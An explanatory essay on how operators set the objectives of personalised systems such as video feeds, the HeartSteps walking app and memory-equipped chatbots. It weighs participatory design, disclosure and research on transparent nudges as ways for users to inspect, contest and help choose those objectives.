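# How users can inspect, contest and help choose the objectives of personalised behaviour-shaping systems

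## How a personalised system shapes behaviour and where its objective comes from

A personalised behaviour-shaping system predicts how an individual will respond and uses the prediction to influence what that person does. Examples include video feeds, navigation apps, health apps that prompt people to walk and chatbots that remember earlier conversations. The company or public body that runs the system is its operator. The system's objective is the quantity the operator builds it to increase, such as minutes watched or steps walked. Legal criticism of these systems long centred on the personal data they collect and whether people had agreed to the collection. Who sets the objective, and whether the people affected can find out what it is, challenge it or help set it, is a separate question.

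### The feedback loop

HeartSteps is a simple example of how a personalised system shapes behaviour. Researchers built the app to get people with early-stage high blood pressure to walk more. At times of day the user has picked, it either suggests a walk or sends nothing.

*Did we personalize?* (2023), an analysis of data from the trial, lists the data the app starts from: steps in the past half hour, yesterday's total, how active the person has been around this time of day over the past week, location, the temperature there, and how many of the app's screens they have opened. Records like these, together with whatever the system infers from them, make up the user model, also called a profile. The algorithm uses this model to predict how many steps the person will take in the next thirty minutes with a suggestion and how many without one. Broadly, the larger the predicted gain, the more likely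 the app is to send one. Half an hour later, the activity tracker supplies the actual count. The algorithm then revises its estimate of how this person responds and repeats the process with the new estimate.

Reinforcement learning is a branch of computing in which a program improves its choices by trying them and recording the results. The circumstances it observes are called the state, its choice is the action, and the number it is designed to increase is the reward. In HeartSteps, the reward is the logarithm of the step count in the thirty minutes after the decision. The logarithm makes going from 100 steps to 200 count as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so using it involves a judgement about whose extra steps matter most.

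An algorithm can learn what a prompt does only if it sometimes sends one and sometimes doesn't. For one week of the trial, the app sent its suggestions with fixed probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey that uses HeartSteps as its case study, notes that researchers can experiment like this only so much, because people who get too many prompts find them a burden, get used to them or stop using the app. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reported that seven of the first eight participants walked more in the half hour after a decision time than they had in their first week, when the app sent no prompts. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the prompts from everything else that changed.

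### Speed humps, navigation apps and hypernudges

Much of the vocabulary for discussing such loops comes from the legal scholar Karen Yeung, whose *'Hypernudge'* (2016) treats them as a form of regulation, in the broad sense of an organised attempt to manage behaviour towards a goal. Drawing on earlier theorists, she splits any regulatory system into three parts, which gather information, set a standard and change behaviour to meet it. In a thermostat, these are the thermometer, the set point and the heating switch, and whoever last turned the dial chose the set point. In HeartSteps, the tracker gathers the information, the reward supplies the standard and the prompt changes behaviour.

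Yeung contrasts a speed hump with the navigation function of Google Maps. Neither compels drivers, who can take the hump at speed if they will put up with the jolt, or drive past a suggested turning they dislike. But the hump is the same for everyone and slows an ambulance on a call as much as it slows a commuter, whereas Google Maps responds to a missed turning by working out a new route from the car's current position and live traffic data.

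A nudge, in the sense popularised by the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, is a change in how a choice is presented that predictably alters what people do, without forbidding any option or much changing what the options cost. Yeung calls the navigation app's kind of influence a hypernudge, meaning a personalised nudge that the system continually updates from data. She describes the updating as running in three directions. The system rearranges a person's choices in response to their behaviour, sends data back to the operator, who may put them to other uses, and adjusts to trends across the whole population of users. The scale also differs, since a hump affects a car or two at a time, while one change to Facebook's ranking can reach millions of people at once.

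Mills (2022), in *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge*, criticises the concept from the perspective of behavioural science. He doubts that a speed hump is a nudge, since a nudge should be easy to ignore and a hump can damage the car. He also denies that personalisation is what makes a hypernudge. He cites a programme that texted American high-school students about their financial aid applications, telling those who had not begun to begin and those partway through to finish. These messages were personalised, but a short script could have chosen them using records the schools already had. Mills defines a hypernudge as a system of nudges that changes over time and in response to feedback, distinguished by how fast it changes and how many data sources it uses. His objection to the speed hump example does not undermine Yeung's contrast between fixed and adaptive influence. His definition improves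 on hers in one respect, because it directs attention to the whole system. The operator's influence lies in the loop that decides when to send the next suggestion to take a walk, even though each suggestion is an ordinary nudge.

Yeung also distinguishes automated decisions from guidance. A ticket machine or an automatic credit check makes the decision itself, while a search engine arranges the options and leaves the decision to the person. People can read any search result, but most look only at the first page or two. Feeds also guide people through ranking. According to figures Yeung cites from the mid-2010s, the average Facebook user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at 300, so the ranking determined most of what that person saw.

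The line between the two types is less firm than it looks. *Algorithmic regulation* (Ulbricht and Yeung, 2021) discusses an analysis of Uber's driver app by Eyert, Irgmaier and Ulbricht. Uber's public statements stress drivers' autonomy, and the app formally gave them guidance. But Eyert and colleagues found that drivers could hardly depart from what the app proposed, because Uber measured their compliance closely and could exclude them from the platform. How much freedom guidance leaves depends on the consequences of ignoring it, and a person scrolling through videos loses almost nothing by ignoring the top item.

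### Who sets the objective

Yeung writes that a hypernudge continuously updates the standard as well as its enforcement. This could mislead, because it is true only of the momentary standard, such as which turning to take, which video to watch or when to respond to a prompt. The objective from which the system derives those standards does not change each time they do. Google Maps may revise a route ten times on one journey, but its objective each time is the quickest route. Ulbricht and Yeung make this distinction when they describe such systems as dynamic in form and rigid in purpose, though open to reprogramming. They add that operators often impose the rules without negotiating them with the people who must live under them.

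Some systems have no such clear purpose. Bellanova and de Goede, whose work Ulbricht and Yeung also discuss, studied programmes that search airline passenger records and bank transfers for signs of terrorism, and found that the goal of "security" could be vague and change along the way. The description fits consumer systems better, because a ranking algorithm needs a number to rank by, and somebody has to choose that number before the system has any users.

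Short-video feeds are the clearest case. Their operators want to know what people care about but cannot observe it, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. On Facebook Reels the proxies were mostly likes, shares and watch time. Meta also asked viewers, in the feed, how well a video matched their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that, judged against these answers, the company's older rules for guessing interests had a precision of 48.3 per cent, meaning that viewers confirmed fewer than half of the videos the rules marked as a match. Meta's engineers then trained a model to predict the survey answer for videos that nobody had rated, which raised the precision to 63.2 per cent, and added the prediction to the formula that produces the final ranking. In a test with more than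 ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent.

These are the company's own figures, but there is little reason to doubt that many viewers got a somewhat better feed. Viewers supplied the data, and Meta made the decisions. It wrote the survey question, chose to give videos with a good predicted answer a "modest boost", and counted the result a success partly because retention went up, meaning more people kept coming back.

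The walking app has a more benevolent operator but much the same structure. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* notes that the reward in HeartSteps could be a function of step counts, of how people feel about physical activity, or of how much they use the app. Improving one of these may not improve the others. A person might walk more but come to resent it, or open the app every day without walking more. The researchers choose the purpose of the prompts, although users can choose when they may arrive.

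The objective of a chatbot with a memory is harder to locate because it is spread across the training data, the instructions to human raters and the operator's standing instructions to the model, rather than written in a single formula. The operator trains the underlying model before a given user starts using it, typically by rewarding the kinds of reply that the raters preferred. The chatbot's notes about a person then affect how it words its advice to that person. A user can ask for shorter or blunter answers and will usually get them, but the request doesn't change the objective used in training.

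Navigation is a partial exception, since the driver enters the destination. A feed gives users no equivalent way to set a goal. Their only formal input is usually a click to accept the terms of service, and Yeung argues that such a click authorises very little.

### Two videos and one weight

A small example with invented numbers makes the operator's choice visible. A feed has two videos to rank for a user called Mia. For each it has predicted the chance that she will watch to the end and the chance that she will later say the video was worth her time. It combines the two predictions into a score:

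score = w × (chance she watches to the end) + (1 − w) × (chance she later says it was worth her time)

The weight w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one part of the objective counts relative to the other.

| | Watches to the end | Worth her time | Score at w = 0.9 | Score at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Video B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

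At w = 0.9 Mia sees video A first, and at w = 0.5 she sees video B first. Video A scores 0.20 higher on finishing and video B scores 0.40 higher on being worth her time, so A ranks first whenever 0.20 × w is greater than 0.40 × (1 − w), which means w is above 2/3. The predictions about Mia are the same in both columns of scores. Even if they were perfectly accurate, the ranking would still depend on w, which describes the operator's priorities. Improving the predictions, where most engineering effort goes, does not help determine what w should be.

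Real feeds use the same form with many more terms. X (formerly Twitter) describes the final score of a post in its "For You" feed as a weighted combination of the predicted probabilities that the user will engage with the post in various ways. According to an account that Yeung cites, Facebook's feed began with software engineers assigning points to features of posts on the basis of essentially arbitrary judgement.

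Operators also change a system's objectives. When Twitter published its ranking code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the high weight the formula gave to the chance of a "not interested" response. It also welcomed the fact that the formula appeared to ignore whether a user paused over a post, because people slow down for trashy content that they would never pass on. In 2026 X opened more of its code, and Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reported that the release included parameters used to weigh the different signals. Elon Musk, who owns X, has since announced a model for predicting more accurately how long people will spend viewing a post, so the company has chosen to work on a signal that its 2023 formula seemed to leave out. According to IBTimes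 UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, X has not disclosed how much viewing time will count against the existing signals.

An error in a proxy can have much the same effect as a change of weight. Playtech.ro's *Musk își cere scuze pentru videoclipurile proaste* reported that X's iPhone app was counting the time people spent on videos twice, and that Musk apologised for the poor-quality clips that had filled their feeds as a result. Double counting makes videos look more absorbing than they are, and a user cannot tell this error from a deliberate decision to favour video. A proxy can also mislead when the measurement is correct. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes Stanford-led research that found that X's feed treats outrage as interest and fills with posts that provoke it. In Mia's case, video A may be the one that made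 her angry enough to watch to the end.

The operator's setup determines what Mia can do about w. Inspection means she can find out the objective (here, w = 0.9) and what her user model predicts (here, a 0.60 chance that she finishes video A). Contestation means she can challenge the ranking, the user model or the value of w with someone who must answer her and can change what she challenges. Contestability is the property of the system and the organisation around it that makes such a challenge possible and effective. Participation in the objective means she has a share, alone or with other users, in deciding what w should be, or whether finishing a video should count at all.

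## Telling behaviour shaping from participatory design

In participatory design, the people who will use a system, or whom it will affect, share in decisions about it. The practice grew out of arguments between Scandinavian trade unions and employers, decades before feeds and chatbots, over who should decide what workplace computers were for. A personalised system responds to everything its users do, which can make it look participatory even if they have no share in deciding its objectives.

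### Designing with the unions

At its 1970 annual meeting, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved to examine new technology from the workers' side. The union worked on this with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard from January 1971 until 1973. The project led to technology agreements, textbooks and training courses (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, *User Participation*, 1994). DEMOS, a Swedish project that ran from 1975 to 1979, proposed a model for negotiations between unions and management over the introduction of computers.

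Bjerknes and Bratteteig list three reasons that researchers of the time gave for involving users. The first is that users know things about the work that designers don't, so the system will fit better. The second is that people who have taken part have realistic expectations and resist the change less. The third is that members of an organisation have a right to take part in decisions likely to affect their work. Only this last reason gives people a claim on the decision itself. An employer can accept the first two purely out of self-interest, and they would also justify Meta's survey of Reels viewers.

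In *Scandinavian Design*, Ehn derives that claim from the democratic ideal that everyone should have the right to participate equally in decisions about their own life. Ehn worked on DEMOS, whose researchers thought managers and workers wanted different things from the same machine. They rejected the view that conflicts inside a firm are misunderstandings that good analysis can clear up, and they deliberately took the workers' side. If they were right, a designer cannot find the right objective by studying the organisation more carefully, because the organisation has no single objective.

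Sweden's Joint Regulation Act of 1977 required employers to negotiate with the local union before making major changes in production, and let the union open negotiations on any production issue. But if the two sides could not agree, the employer decided alone. Ehn reports considerable disappointment among union members who had expected more. He also writes that unions knew how to bargain over wages, where demands are clear and often numerical, but had only vague aims for the design of computer systems. Workers needed technical knowledge to turn their experience into demands.

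UTOPIA, which ran from 1981 to 1984, tried to get round this difficulty. Researchers and the Nordic Graphical Union set out to design a computer system for laying out newspaper pages and processing images. Formal diagrams proved too abstract for the print workers to discuss, so the team built mock-ups, with paper boxes standing in for the mouse and the laser printer, and the workers showed what they needed by acting out the job. The project produced a specification and then a pilot system, which several newspapers tried. The vendor ran short of capital before it could finish a commercial product, and the system never went into use.

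Bjerknes and Bratteteig raise a more serious objection to UTOPIA than its commercial failure. The project worked on behalf of one trade, but the composing room also employed typists, mostly women, whose jobs the new technology put at risk. They found little trace of the typists' interests in the agreements the project approved. They judged that UTOPIA helped graphical workers at the expense of women and unskilled men. The criticism also applies to feeds, which affect the people who make the videos as well as those who watch them.

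### A profile needs no answer

UTOPIA's designers needed the print workers' knowledge and could make little progress without them. The operator of a feed, by contrast, can keep improving its predictions without asking anyone anything.

In *Smart Technologies and Our Sense of Self*, Delacroix and Veale (2019) argue that the central problem with profiling is that it can define a person without her taking part. They describe a person's sense of self as moving back and forth between how events and other people define her and how she defines herself through what she makes of them. A company can build a profile that accurately anticipates her moves and desires "without any need for active input". The company, and anyone else who relies on the technology, then treats her as the person in the profile, whether or not she has contributed to it.

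Their main example is a father who feels his temper rising but also wants to be a patient parent. Noticing that conflict might help him change. If a system detects the first physical signs of his anger and adjusts the surroundings to remove or mask the cause, the evening goes more smoothly, but he loses an occasion to find out what sort of parent he is. Delacroix and Veale fear that people in such an environment would come to fit their profiles, a claim that needs separate evidence.

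They even suggest that profiling could in the long run amount to "social cruelty", the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni's term for a class of wrongs that includes slavery and torture. This is hard to accept for a video feed, which Mia can close. Their argument is also philosophical, and they don't measure whether years of profiling change anyone's sense of self. But they don't need such measurements to show that a profiling system can fully succeed by its operator's measure while the person it profiles has no say, whereas a participatory project that left out its participants would have failed by definition.

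Delacroix's *From agency-enhancement intentions to profile-based optimisation tools* (2018) makes a related argument about judgement. She compares the ability to question accepted practices to a muscle. The more people hand over choices about how to live to profile-based tools, the weaker this "normative muscle" becomes, and the less able they are to notice that a tool is steering them badly. If her argument is correct, a right to challenge a system will do little for people who have lost the habit of challenging anything. She offers the idea as a "provocation", largely in the form of a question. Researchers could test whether long reliance on such tools makes people worse at questioning them, but she reports no such test. People may well let an app choose their music and still question accepted practices in other areas, such as politics.

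### Four questions

Operators do ask users things, and users do influence what they see. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of building a recommender system, software that decides which items to show each person. The designers spot an opportunity, try out their idea on stored data, sometimes show it to a small group of users, and then release it to some users while measuring clicks, time spent or purchases. Users take part mainly as evaluators, and they can evaluate only what the designers chose to measure. The paper separates control over how a system operates, which a settings page provides, from power over how people design and evaluate it, which participatory design aims to give users.

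Combining their distinction, the Scandinavian history and the criticism of profiling gives a test of four questions, though none of these authors sets it out in this form.

1. **Who may state the goal?** In UTOPIA the union helped decide what the system was for. In most feeds only the operator does.
2. **Does what a person says count as a reason, or only as data?** A reason is something that another person has to consider and answer. Data changes a prediction, and nobody has to consider it. If Mia reports that video A was not worth her time, the feed can lower one of its estimates. If she argues that finishing a video should not count for so much, she needs someone to argue with.
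3. **Can she change the objective, or only the prediction?** Suppose Mia presses "not interested" and the system cuts its estimate that she will finish video A from 0.60 to 0.40. With w at 0.9, the video's score falls from 0.56 to 0.38. Video B, at 0.42, now comes first, and Mia seems to have got her way. But w is still 0.9. A new video with A's original predictions will score 0.56 and go straight to the top.
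4. **Can she do so after launch?** A page-layout program stays much as its designers left it. A personalised system goes on learning, so people may discover what its objective does to them only after months of use. Ekstrand and colleagues therefore want users to keep reviewing a system's behaviour and to have a part in redesigning it or removing features.

The table applies the test to a simple navigation app that always seeks the quickest route, a feed ranked by engagement, and a hypothetical version of the HeartSteps walking app that patients help design.

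| | Navigation app | Engagement-ranked feed | Walking app designed with patients (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who states the goal | The driver picks the destination, the operator picks the routing criterion | The operator | Patients and researchers together |
| Reason or data | Data | Data | Patients' arguments are reasons, their step counts are data |
| Objective or prediction | The destination, but not the criterion | Only the prediction | Both |
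| After launch | A new destination at any time | The prediction at any time, the objective never | Yes, if the patients keep their share in decisions |

The navigation app lets the driver set one part of the objective, her destination, but not the other, the criterion for ranking routes. If she has a nervous passenger and would rather stay on the wide, familiar road, she can ignore a turning, but the app's new route may well include the next narrow street. The app has no way to register her disagreement. An option to avoid certain kinds of road would give her some control over the criterion, though the operator would still decide which options to offer.

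For the feed, the answer about data can be misleading because some of the data is people's opinions. Meta surveyed viewers for their opinions, but those viewers did not decide how much their opinions should count.

HeartSteps currently has a goal that its users can be expected to share. Delacroix and Veale regard attempts to change people's habits as relatively uncontroversial when the participant knows the aim and has agreed to it, and they give exercise as an example. But agreeing to an aim gives users less say than helping to define it. If patients chose the reward with the researchers, they might argue that someone who walks more but resents it is not a success, and the group might then include people's feelings about activity in the reward as well as their steps. The app could still model and prompt each person almost exactly as it does now.

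This shows that personal modelling and participation are separate dimensions. The algorithm needs a reward, but it works the same way regardless of who chose that reward. A system can therefore model each user in detail and still let users help choose its objective.

Users can take part in designing a system that does not model them individually. In the Florence project, which ran in Norway from 1984 to 1987, nurses and researchers built computer systems for daily work on hospital wards. They based the systems on the nurses' professional language and skills, and judged them by their benefit to the people using them, as distinct from the hospital as a whole. The pilot system did not need to predict how any particular nurse would respond to a prompt, and the wards went on using it after the project formally ended.

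The walking app is only a thought experiment, so it shows that the combination is possible but not how well it would work. Ekstrand and colleagues concede that most of the work of adapting participatory methods to recommender systems remains to be done. Some research systems have included a limited form of user participation. Delacroix and Veale describe a news recommender, proposed by Webster and Vassileva in 2007, that showed each user a map of her social network. She could move a friend closer or further away to change how much that friend influenced what she saw. She was in effect setting weights in a personalised system, although the designers had chosen which weights she could set.

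### The Fun Palace

In 1961 the theatre director Joan Littlewood and the architect Cedric Price began work on the Fun Palace, an early plan to combine participation with behaviour shaping. It was to be a huge steel frame beside the Thames in which cranes would move walls, floors and ceilings to suit whatever people wanted to do there, but it was never built. *The Fun Palace* (2025), an article on the project's influence on museums, explains that Littlewood and Price saw visitors as the experts on their own leisure and wanted them to determine the building's form. This did not settle how hundreds of visitors with different wishes would agree on one layout. In 1963 Littlewood and Price brought in Gordon Pask, a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves through feedback.

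Temizel (2025), in *Can a project survive obsolescence?*, reconstructs Pask's scheme from committee minutes of January 1965. Visitors would rate the activity they had just done in a particular space and say what they wanted to do next. One device would look for patterns in the ratings and another in the choices. A computer program would then assign activities to spaces, show visitors the result and start again with their new ratings. The program had to keep two figures high, a "mixing measure" and a "utilisation measure", both calculated from how people used groups of spaces. A third figure, for variety, could keep the surroundings novel enough to hold people's attention without confusing them. Roy Ascott, another member of the project, designed an information point that would use the record of earlier searches to suggest activities visitors might not have thought of.

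This scheme is close to a modern recommender system, and it was also a plan for changing people. One of Pask's diagrams includes the labels "unmodified people" and "modified people", and he discussed using screens and communication channels to control visitors while entertaining them. Some critics have called the scheme a system of social control that treated human beings as data. Others, according to *The Fun Palace*, emphasise how open the exchange between visitors and building would have been, and scholars have not settled the matter.

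Temizel defends Pask by arguing that "control" here had a narrow technical meaning, the building's ability to learn from its users and produce new arrangements with them. Visitors would change the building's behaviour and the building would change theirs, which in his view removes the hierarchy between them. Mutual influence is a fair reading of the diagrams, but it does not imply that the hierarchy is gone. A room and its heater also affect each other, but whoever set the thermostat still decides the temperature. In Temizel's own reconstruction, visitors supply ratings and choices, and the program balances these against mixing, utilisation and variety. Visitors have no way to ask for less mixing and more quiet. Pask's scheme gave them continuous influence over what happened in the building, more than a speed hump or a theatre seat would, but left the measures of success to its designers.

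### The case for inferring what people want

There is a serious argument that most people gain more from a good prediction than from a share in decisions. In Delacroix's account of this argument, which she goes on to attack, people choose with little information and flawed rules of thumb, even when they choose a partner for life. If a system with far more data can recommend something better, it helps them become who they want to be, and they have little reason to insist on choosing unaided. She and Veale accept part of this, writing that personalisation reduces the mental effort of choosing, adapts technology to people's needs and helps them find their way through more information than anybody could read. Stated preferences also have weaknesses. Someone may ask for documentaries because she likes to think of herself as a person who watches them, and then never finish one.

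The claim that inference serves people better depends on what counts as better. Meta could check its guesses about viewers' interests only because it had asked some of them. Without such a check, the operator can show only that people did more of what it predicted or wanted, which is also true of a person who regrets an evening of videos. Even a very accurate system therefore needs a standard from outside its own predictions, and either the people affected help set that standard or someone else sets it for them.

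Delacroix replies that the data leaves out the skilled intuitions people gain from long experience with good feedback. A designer who sees intuition and habit only as sources of error will try to manipulate them, even when they might have shown that the system was wrong. She adds that some choices depend on what kind of person someone hopes to be, which no amount of behavioural data can settle. This reply is strongest for an app that advises on a career or a relationship, and fairly weak for one that picks the next song. Delacroix and Veale also question the idea that a system uncovers hidden preferences. They suggest that designers may think of themselves as archaeologists but are closer to architects, because what they build can shape what people want.

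The appeal to effort is harder to dismiss, and it counts against some proposals for participation. Delacroix and Veale would like users to monitor what a system has learned and to give it regular, creative input, which sounds tiring. They admit that many tools meant to prompt reflection are a burden, with little guarantee that anyone will engage with them. But personalisation mostly saves people the effort of making many small choices, and they can hand those over while keeping a say in the aim. Mia doesn't have to rank her own videos. If she could say once that being glad she watched should count for as much as watching to the end, which in the example means moving w from 0.9 to 0.5, the feed could go on inferring everything else. That would take less effort than pressing "not interested" on every new video that resembles A.

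## Making the objective and the user model open to inspection

Mia cannot ask for a different w if she doesn't know that her feed has one. Before users can challenge an objective or help set it, someone outside the company must be able to find out what it is. An operator that agrees to disclose it must still decide what to reveal, who may see it and in what form.

### What to reveal

Suppose the operator truthfully announces both parts of the objective it uses to rank videos, which are the chance that a viewer will finish a video and the chance that she will later say it was worth her time. Mia still can't tell whether she will see video A or video B first, because their order depends on w, which the operator hasn't disclosed.

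| What Mia knows | What she can work out |
|---|---|
| Both parts of the objective | Either video could lead |
| Both parts, and that w is 0.9 | Finishing counts nine times as much as being worth her time, but either video could still lead |
| Both parts and the predictions about her, but not w | A leads if w is above 2/3, B if it is below |
| Both parts, the predictions and w | A leads, by 0.56 to 0.42 |

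She therefore needs both the weight and the predictions. A list of the videos she has watched would not be enough, because the feed ranks videos by what it has inferred from that list. Similarly, a user who reads the notes a chatbot has stored about her learns what it recorded, but not which kinds of reply its operator rewarded in training.

Operators also run experiments on their users. In a study published in 2014, Facebook altered the News Feeds of nearly 700,000 people to test whether the emotions in the posts they saw would affect what they posted. Critics objected that the company had not told these users about the experiment. Facebook replied that they had consented by accepting its terms of service. Yeung recounts that the company's chief technology officer later admitted it had mishandled the study.

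Experiments can also make a disclosure false for some users. If the operator tests w = 0.5 on one user in a hundred, a published value of 0.9 is wrong for those users. Mia needs to know whether she is in a test and what result the operator hopes to see. She also needs to hear about later changes, which can be frequent. Yeung reports that in the mid-2010s Facebook typically changed its News Feed algorithm two or three times a week.

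### Who should see it, and in what form

Different people need different parts of this information. Mia mostly needs to know why a video is at the top and what would put another one there. An auditor with access to the running system can check that w is 0.9 and that the app measures finishing correctly. Researchers need data on many users at once, because some kinds of steering can't be seen in any one person's feed. Yeung discusses "digital gerrymandering", the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term for a platform using its power over what people see to influence how they vote. A user who sees few posts in favour of a candidate cannot tell whether the platform has hidden some or her friends wrote only a few.

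Yeung imagines two notices that Facebook might give about such a practice. In the first, the company says it built its algorithm to foster its own commercial success. She finds this inadequate because it doesn't warn users about the technique. In the second, the company admits that the feed encourages users to favour the candidates Facebook favours, and a user who objects can at least leave. Wording matters in the same way for an ordinary feed. "We show you videos you'll love" gives Mia nothing to act on. She could learn what the operator has chosen from a notice that is also short, such as "we count finishing a video nine times as much as being glad you watched it".

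Where people find the information also matters. Graziosi (2026) proposes labels for features that affect digital well-being. A label for infinite scroll, for example, could explain its possible effect on time and attention and let users switch it off. This would be more useful than a paragraph in the terms of service, but switching off the scroll would not change w.

Whether users follow advice more closely after a disclosure is a poor test of its value for inspection, though operators may judge it that way. An investor who sees her profile, thinks it misdescribes her and ignores the advice has made good use of the information. Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, studied an online investment platform that explained its recommendations by reference to the user's profile. They conclude that such explanations are "not a universal lever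 for adherence". Desktop users who had already chosen safer portfolios than recommended moved further from the advice when they saw the explanation, although this pattern disappeared once the researchers allowed for users' experience of the platform.

### The case for disclosure and an easy way out

One view is that users have no further complaint once operators disclose what they are doing and make it easy to refuse. It draws on Sunstein and Thaler, whose definition of a nudge requires that people keep all their options. Every feed has to put something first, so some influence on Mia is unavoidable, and she can reasonably demand only that it be open and easy to escape. If she knows that w is 0.9 and doesn't switch to a feed in date order, though it would take one tap, a critic who still objects is overriding her judgement about her own evening. Public opinion gives this view some support.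 Surveys by Sunstein and the behavioural economist Lucia Reisch found that solid majorities of Europeans and Americans support nudges, and other research finds more support for open nudges than for covert ones.

Yeung accepts that liberal political theory, which emphasises individual choice, offers few grounds for objecting to a technique that the operator has properly disclosed and the user has agreed to. But she argues that in practice users rarely give such informed consent.

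People don't read privacy notices. Yeung cites a 2008 estimate by McDonald and Cranor that reading every privacy policy a person encounters would take 244 hours a year, or more than six working weeks. Shorter notices leave out details that people need for an informed decision, but full ones overwhelm them, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls the transparency paradox. Many privacy harms also build up across hundreds of services, so a person who weighs each agreement separately will underestimate the total harm.

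People's privacy preferences are also malleable. Experiments show that defaults and page design easily change how much people disclose, because most are unsure what harm disclosure will do them and rely on cues. The operator designs the consent page, so it can use defaults and design to steer people into accepting its nudges.

A notice also cannot describe purposes that nobody has thought of yet. Yeung cites a Microsoft privacy lawyer, Ryan Harkins, who observed that the point of collecting data on this scale is to find unexpected uses for it later. Facebook's users could not have foreseen the emotion experiment when they accepted its terms, and the company had probably not thought of it then either. Facebook could still have told the people affected just before the experiment and let them opt out.

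Yeung's last argument would apply even if every user read every notice. She holds that people have a right not to be deceived that is separate from their right to privacy, so an operator with consent to use someone's data still needs specific consent to steer them with techniques that bypass deliberation. She imagines a cafeteria manager who puts up a sign explaining that the healthier dishes are at the front because customers are then more likely to choose them. The sign might cure the deception, especially if customers can eat elsewhere, but many people feel that they cannot leave a dominant online service so easily.

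Most of this evidence concerns privacy policies, and some of it applies less strongly to a well-made disclosure of the objective. Mia could read a sentence about w in a few seconds. But she could still agree to 0.9 on Monday and get 0.95 on Friday, and the operator would still have designed the button she pressed to agree. Yeung objects to treating disclosure as a licence for whatever the operator then does. That is no reason to withhold the information, since an auditor or a journalist can use a disclosure that ordinary users never read.

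### Whether nudges still work when people know about them

Yeung expects the cafeteria sign to weaken the nudge and quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens, who wrote that such techniques "work best in the dark". If Bovens is right, disclosure protects people directly, because they notice the influence and resist it.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested this on a serious choice. They asked alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the New York Times to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which treatments a person would want if too ill to speak. It covered five treatments, including resuscitation and feeding tubes. For each one, participants could accept it, decline it in favour of comfort, or leave the decision to somebody else. The researchers randomly gave each person a form with either the comfort answers or the life-prolonging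 answers already ticked. They told some participants about the ticked answers beforehand and others only afterwards, explaining in both cases that another group had received the opposite form. Everyone then filled in the directive again with nothing ticked. (The paper gives the number of participants as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another.)

| Share of answers choosing comfort, average of five treatments | Comfort ticked at first | Prolonging life ticked at first | Difference |
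|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, not yet told | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| First choice, told beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second choice with nothing ticked, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The warning seems to have weakened the default's effect without removing it. Among people warned beforehand, the effect was statistically significant for the five treatments combined, but dialysis was the only individual treatment for which it was significant. Neither the defaults nor the warnings changed answers to a more general question about the goal of care. More than three-quarters of each group preferred comfort. The defaults seem to have influenced people more where their views were less settled.

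The researchers took the result as good news for policymakers, who could be honest about a nudge and still use it. One of them, David Hagmann, said in Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the study that nudges escape ethical concerns only if the default is "actually best for the individual". Whether a commercial feed meets that condition is disputed. The result also means that a warning only partly protects people, so Mia may know that finishing counts for 0.9 and still watch whatever the feed puts first.

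Later experiments mostly found that nudges still work when they are disclosed. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 results from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. Of three corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer striking results, two put the difference close to zero and one raised it to 0.40. In the studies that also included a group with no nudge, disclosure made no significant difference. Some of the disclosures explicitly asked participants to help the researchers, which could have raised compliance for reasons unrelated to transparency.

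In 2023 Sunstein and the political scientist Patrik Michaelsen concluded from the research on defaults that Bovens's conjecture "has been falsified". That conclusion is too strong for nudges in general, since defaults account for 103 of the 117 results that Bruns and colleagues pooled and only two of the studies took place in the field. Michaelsen is more cautious in *Transparency and nudging* (2024). He describes an experiment by Gråd and colleagues in which the share of participants who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62 to 50 per cent when a default was disclosed. He also notes that in several studies only about half the participants, or fewer, could correctly answer a simple question about what had been disclosed. In two others, about a third noticed an undisclosed default, and disclosure raised that share only to almost 60 per cent. Some experiments that found no effect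 of transparency may therefore have compared two groups that knew almost equally little about the nudge.

A default on a form is also a much simpler influence than a feed that adapts to each person. Political advertisements matched to a reader's personality are more like such a feed. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports three studies, with 666, 432 and 669 participants, in which people found matched advertisements more persuasive than unmatched ones, and a pop-up warning made no meaningful difference. The studies measured how persuasive people found the advertisements, not how they voted, but they give little reason to think that labelling a personalised message will cancel its advantage.

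### Rival models of the same person

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argues in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019) that a computer can always model the same person in several ways, sometimes radically different ones, and that no single model is the true one. She therefore questions an assumption made in the discussion so far, that there is one objective and one user model to reveal.

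Her argument starts from a textbook account of machine learning, in which a program learns when its performance at a task, by some measure, improves with experience, meaning data. Designers choose the task, the measure and the data before learning begins, and each choice affects what the program finds. In Mia's feed, the task might be to predict whether she finishes a video. The measure might be how often the prediction is right, and the data might be everything the feed has shown her. Another designer might use only the videos she searched for herself, or predict what she would recommend to a friend a week later. Both designers could do their work well and still produce different profiles of Mia. Publishing w would not reveal how these choices shaped her profile, because w only weighs the ingredients the operator has already chosen.

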